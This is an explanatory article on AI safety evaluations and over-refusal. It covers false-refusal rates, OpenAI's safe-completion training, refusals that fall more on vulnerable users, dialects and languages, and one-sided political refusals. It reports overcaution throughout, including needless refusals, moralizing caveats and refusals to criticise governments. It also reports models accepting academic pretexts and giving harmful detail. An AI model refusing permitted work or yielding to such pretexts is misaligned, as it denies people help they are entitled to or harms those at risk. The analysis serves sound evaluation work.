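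Applying the false refusal rate of 0.34 per cent to all 999,000 legitimate requests in the example gives about 3,400 false refusals, more than three for every abusive request stopped, but this overstates the problem. Anthropic's harmless prompts all deal with sensitive subjects, while most people ask chatbots about things like spreadsheets and recipes. If only one legitimate request in 20 is sensitive, and the model never refuses the others, the number falls to about 170 and roughly 85 per cent of refusals are correct. The number of false refusals therefore depends far more on how common sensitive questions are than on whether the rate is 0.34 or 0.47 per cent.

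Results differed widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the bare model came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from eating disorders and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 did much better on child safety, where on claude.ai it gave harmless responses to 99.98 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 0.17 per cent of the legitimate ones.

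Long conversations were harder. In child safety tests where simulated users worked towards a harmful goal over several messages, the bare model responded appropriately in 84 per cent of conversations (with a margin of error of 6 points). On claude.ai, the model responded appropriately in all of them. In some of the failures, the model accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and gave specific details of how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that the added harm is small because books on protecting children contain the same details. The simulated users always mean harm, so the tests don't measure how often the model wrongly refuses a social worker who asks a long series of honest questions.

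Anthropic ran all of these tests without the classifiers and monitoring used in its live products, so the published rates probably overstate the missed harms in real use and understate the false refusals. Suppose a model misses 5 per cent of abusive requests and a separate filter misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5 per cent of abusive requests get past both. But if each also wrongly stops 0.3 per cent of legitimate requests, together they stop about 0.6 per cent.

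The zero in the table may also be misleading. Anthropic counts a false refusal only when the model declines to engage, so a reluctant, partial answer doesn't qualify. A test on which a model makes no mistakes is also no longer useful for comparing it with the next model, much as OpenAI found with its older, easier safety prompts.

OpenAI replaced those with conversations based on real use that its existing models had handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the text evaluations. In a separate test that combined text and images, it did slightly worse on hate, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely, was more helpful with legitimate ones, and added fewer "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Counting caveats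 as well as refusals is an improvement, since a moralizing answer can discourage people from asking again.

However, testing a new model on prompts that earlier models got wrong can make it look better than it is. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would still do better on those prompts. To rule this out, OpenAI would need fresh prompts chosen without reference to any model's mistakes.

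Google publishes much less information. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports the model's scores as changes from those of Gemini 3.0 Pro. The text safety score changed by a tenth of a percentage point, and Google says it kept unjustified refusals low. Readers can't tell from a change alone whether a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 or one in 20.

### What safe completion rewards

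OpenAI changed how it trains models for these cases with GPT-5, in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on whether they judged the request harmful. That works badly for dual-use questions, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. A user who asks how past attackers got weapons into schools might be a safety officer or someone planning an attack, and a model trained this way has to answer both in full or refuse both.

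Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the replacement in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During training, the model writes a response, and graders score the response rather than the request. One score measures how well the response follows the content policy, another measures how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model won't do something or offering a useful alternative.

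Multiplication has a particular effect, which some invented scores for the school question make clear:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed account of methods an attacker could copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How schools have closed the gaps that past attackers used | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first response scores zero however helpful it is, because its helpfulness score is multiplied by zero. The bare refusal is safe but scores low, whereas a system that had labelled the request harmful would have given it full marks. The model therefore learns to look for the most useful response that the policy allows.

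Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, and also ran a controlled experiment in which the training method was the main difference. Safe completion made models considerably more helpful and also safer, particularly on dual-use questions. The unsafe responses that remained tended to be less dangerous. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. OpenAI tested its own models against its own policies, so the study provides little evidence about whether those policies set the right limits.

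In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 also showed a typical failure of this approach when it declined to give the dose of an illegal drug that a user wanted to inject, but described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic counted responses like this as failures, though it calls its grading deliberately conservative and says that many of them discouraged drug use. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic had already noted that the model gave longer and more detailed answers than the company wanted in such situations. A nurse at a needle exchange might well consider Fable 5.1's response correct. Part of the 5.33 per cent therefore reflects a disagreement about what counts as harm, and a developer could halve or double its error rate by changing the graders' instructions.

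Safe completion works best when part of a request is both harmless and useful. In one influence-operation test, the model helped with the ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but refused to plan coordinated posting or invent past activity for the accounts. That division is sensible, provided the messaging isn't what the operator needed most. When a teenager asks for a slur to use on a classmate, no part of the request is harmless, so the model offers kinder jokes instead, which is effectively a refusal.

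### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of the user before ordinary science and general knowledge questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11 per cent of the questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no description. It also refused to answer questions on subjects such as anatomy, nuclear power and historical events for some users described as being from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for other users.

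Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 for requests that the model tended to refuse anyway. Users who presented themselves as younger, female or Asian American got more refusals. Developers have since replaced both models, so the same gaps may not persist. But most tests use prompts with no information about the user, so they could not detect such gaps.

Speakers of minority dialects have less control over how they come across, because their dialect is in every sentence. Evidence of bias against them comes from the filters companies use to clean training data as well as from hate classifiers. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large collection of web pages that Google had filtered with a list of banned words. The list removed about 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and about 6 per cent of those in white American English. A model trained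 on the remaining documents learns from fewer harmless examples of African American English, which could make it more likely to misread harmless text in that dialect.

People who write in languages other than English can face both errors. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 almost always refused harmful requests in English but was far less reliable in languages with little text online. Anthropic tests its models in seven widely spoken languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), and its headline figure is an average, so it could stay the same if a model got better in English and worse in Hindi. A study by scholars at American universities also found that American models are vulnerable to foreign state controls when they learn from non-English material that governments have shaped (Fortune, 2026).

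There is less evidence on sex education. The closest published figure is probably Anthropic's refusal rate for legitimate child-safety requests on claude.ai, which was 0.17 per cent, or 1.35 per cent (one in 74) for the cheaper Sonnet 5. Such requests could come from teachers, parents and survivors, and refusing them could do more damage than a wrong refusal almost anywhere else. For example, a teenager who is refused may not ask an adult instead.

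Recent models seldom refuse historians' questions about atrocities, but efforts to fix the opposite error, answering requests that should be refused, could change that. Anthropic's reviewers found the model behind Fable 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a request was presented as an academic or historical exercise. If Anthropic trains the model to distrust that explanation, most of the extra refusals will probably go to people who gave it honestly, because historians and students need to give it far more often than extremist recruiters do.

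Content moderators often send slurs and threats in bulk, so their requests look more like abuse than those from any other legitimate job. OpenAI's exception for text that users supply should stop the model from refusing these requests, but a classifier outside the model may not apply that exception. A wrong refusal can itself allow harm, because a threatening post stays online while the moderator finds another way to translate it.

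### The free-expression critique

All of these rates measure a model against its developer's own rules, so a developer can easily improve them by forbidding more. For example, Anthropic's policy allows Claude to refuse to write a sex scene for a novelist, so that refusal doesn't count as a false one. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, therefore measures chatbots against a standard that the companies didn't write.

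Its researchers chose two articles of the UN's covenant on civil and political rights as their standard. Article 20 requires states to ban incitement to hatred. Article 19 gives people the right to look for and share ideas of all kinds, and allows restrictions only if they are set out in law and necessary for an aim such as protecting other people's rights. In their first study, from February 2024, they compared the hate and disinformation policies of six chatbots with these articles and found that none matched. The policies were so broad and vague that users couldn't tell what they banned.

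Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt tested the chatbots with controversial statements, including the claims that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States and that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. They asked the chatbots to argue for these claims and to write Facebook posts on both sides. In an article for The Conversation that year, they wrote that no chatbot would produce a post against transgender women's participation, while most would produce one in favour.

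The one-sided refusals are the most damaging part of the critique. A developer can defend refusing both posts because people can write their own, or writing both because they are ordinary political opinions. Writing only one is much harder to defend unless the other is likely to cause harm, which none of the companies had shown. The finding is based on a few prompts, but a single clear pair is enough to show that a model treats two sides differently, though not how often.

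Most chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of prompts overall. The researchers deliberately chose statements that hurt some people, so this rate doesn't show how often chatbots refuse ordinary political requests. Comparing it with Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.34 per cent doesn't prove progress either, because Anthropic picks prompts that its own policy permits.

Companies can respond to the legal argument by pointing out that the covenant binds governments, and The Future of Free Speech accepts that the standards do not directly apply to private companies. Companies can also argue that a user who can't get a post from one chatbot can write it or try another. This second argument was stronger when chatbots differed more and fewer people relied on them to write. It also doesn't apply to people who don't know that a model has left something out.

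The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, is worried about hidden omissions. In July 2026, its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported that major models sometimes refused to criticise governments, and that the refusals took many forms, which could confuse users. A restriction in one model also spreads to every product that operators build on it. The board asked its questions in English, yet found signs of restrictions that may reflect particular governments' efforts to silence critics. Fortune reports that the board couldn't determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies describe no rule against criticising a head of state, so these would count as false refusals even by the developers' own standards.

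Developers have moved some way towards the critics' position. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) noted, in a review of the group's earlier work, that some models had become more open by April 2025. The report also examined eight AI providers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, and the laws of six jurisdictions. OpenAI had added a commitment to intellectual freedom to its Model Spec in February 2025, and Anthropic lifted its ban on campaigning that September. The critics may not have caused either change, since customers were also complaining and American politics had turned against content moderation.

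In November 2025 Anthropic published a test for one-sided refusals. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite political positions, and a grader checks whether the chatbot helps with both equally willingly and thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides alike in 94 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Llama 4 in 66 per cent. A model could score well by refusing both sides every time, so Anthropic counted refusals separately. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent of requests.
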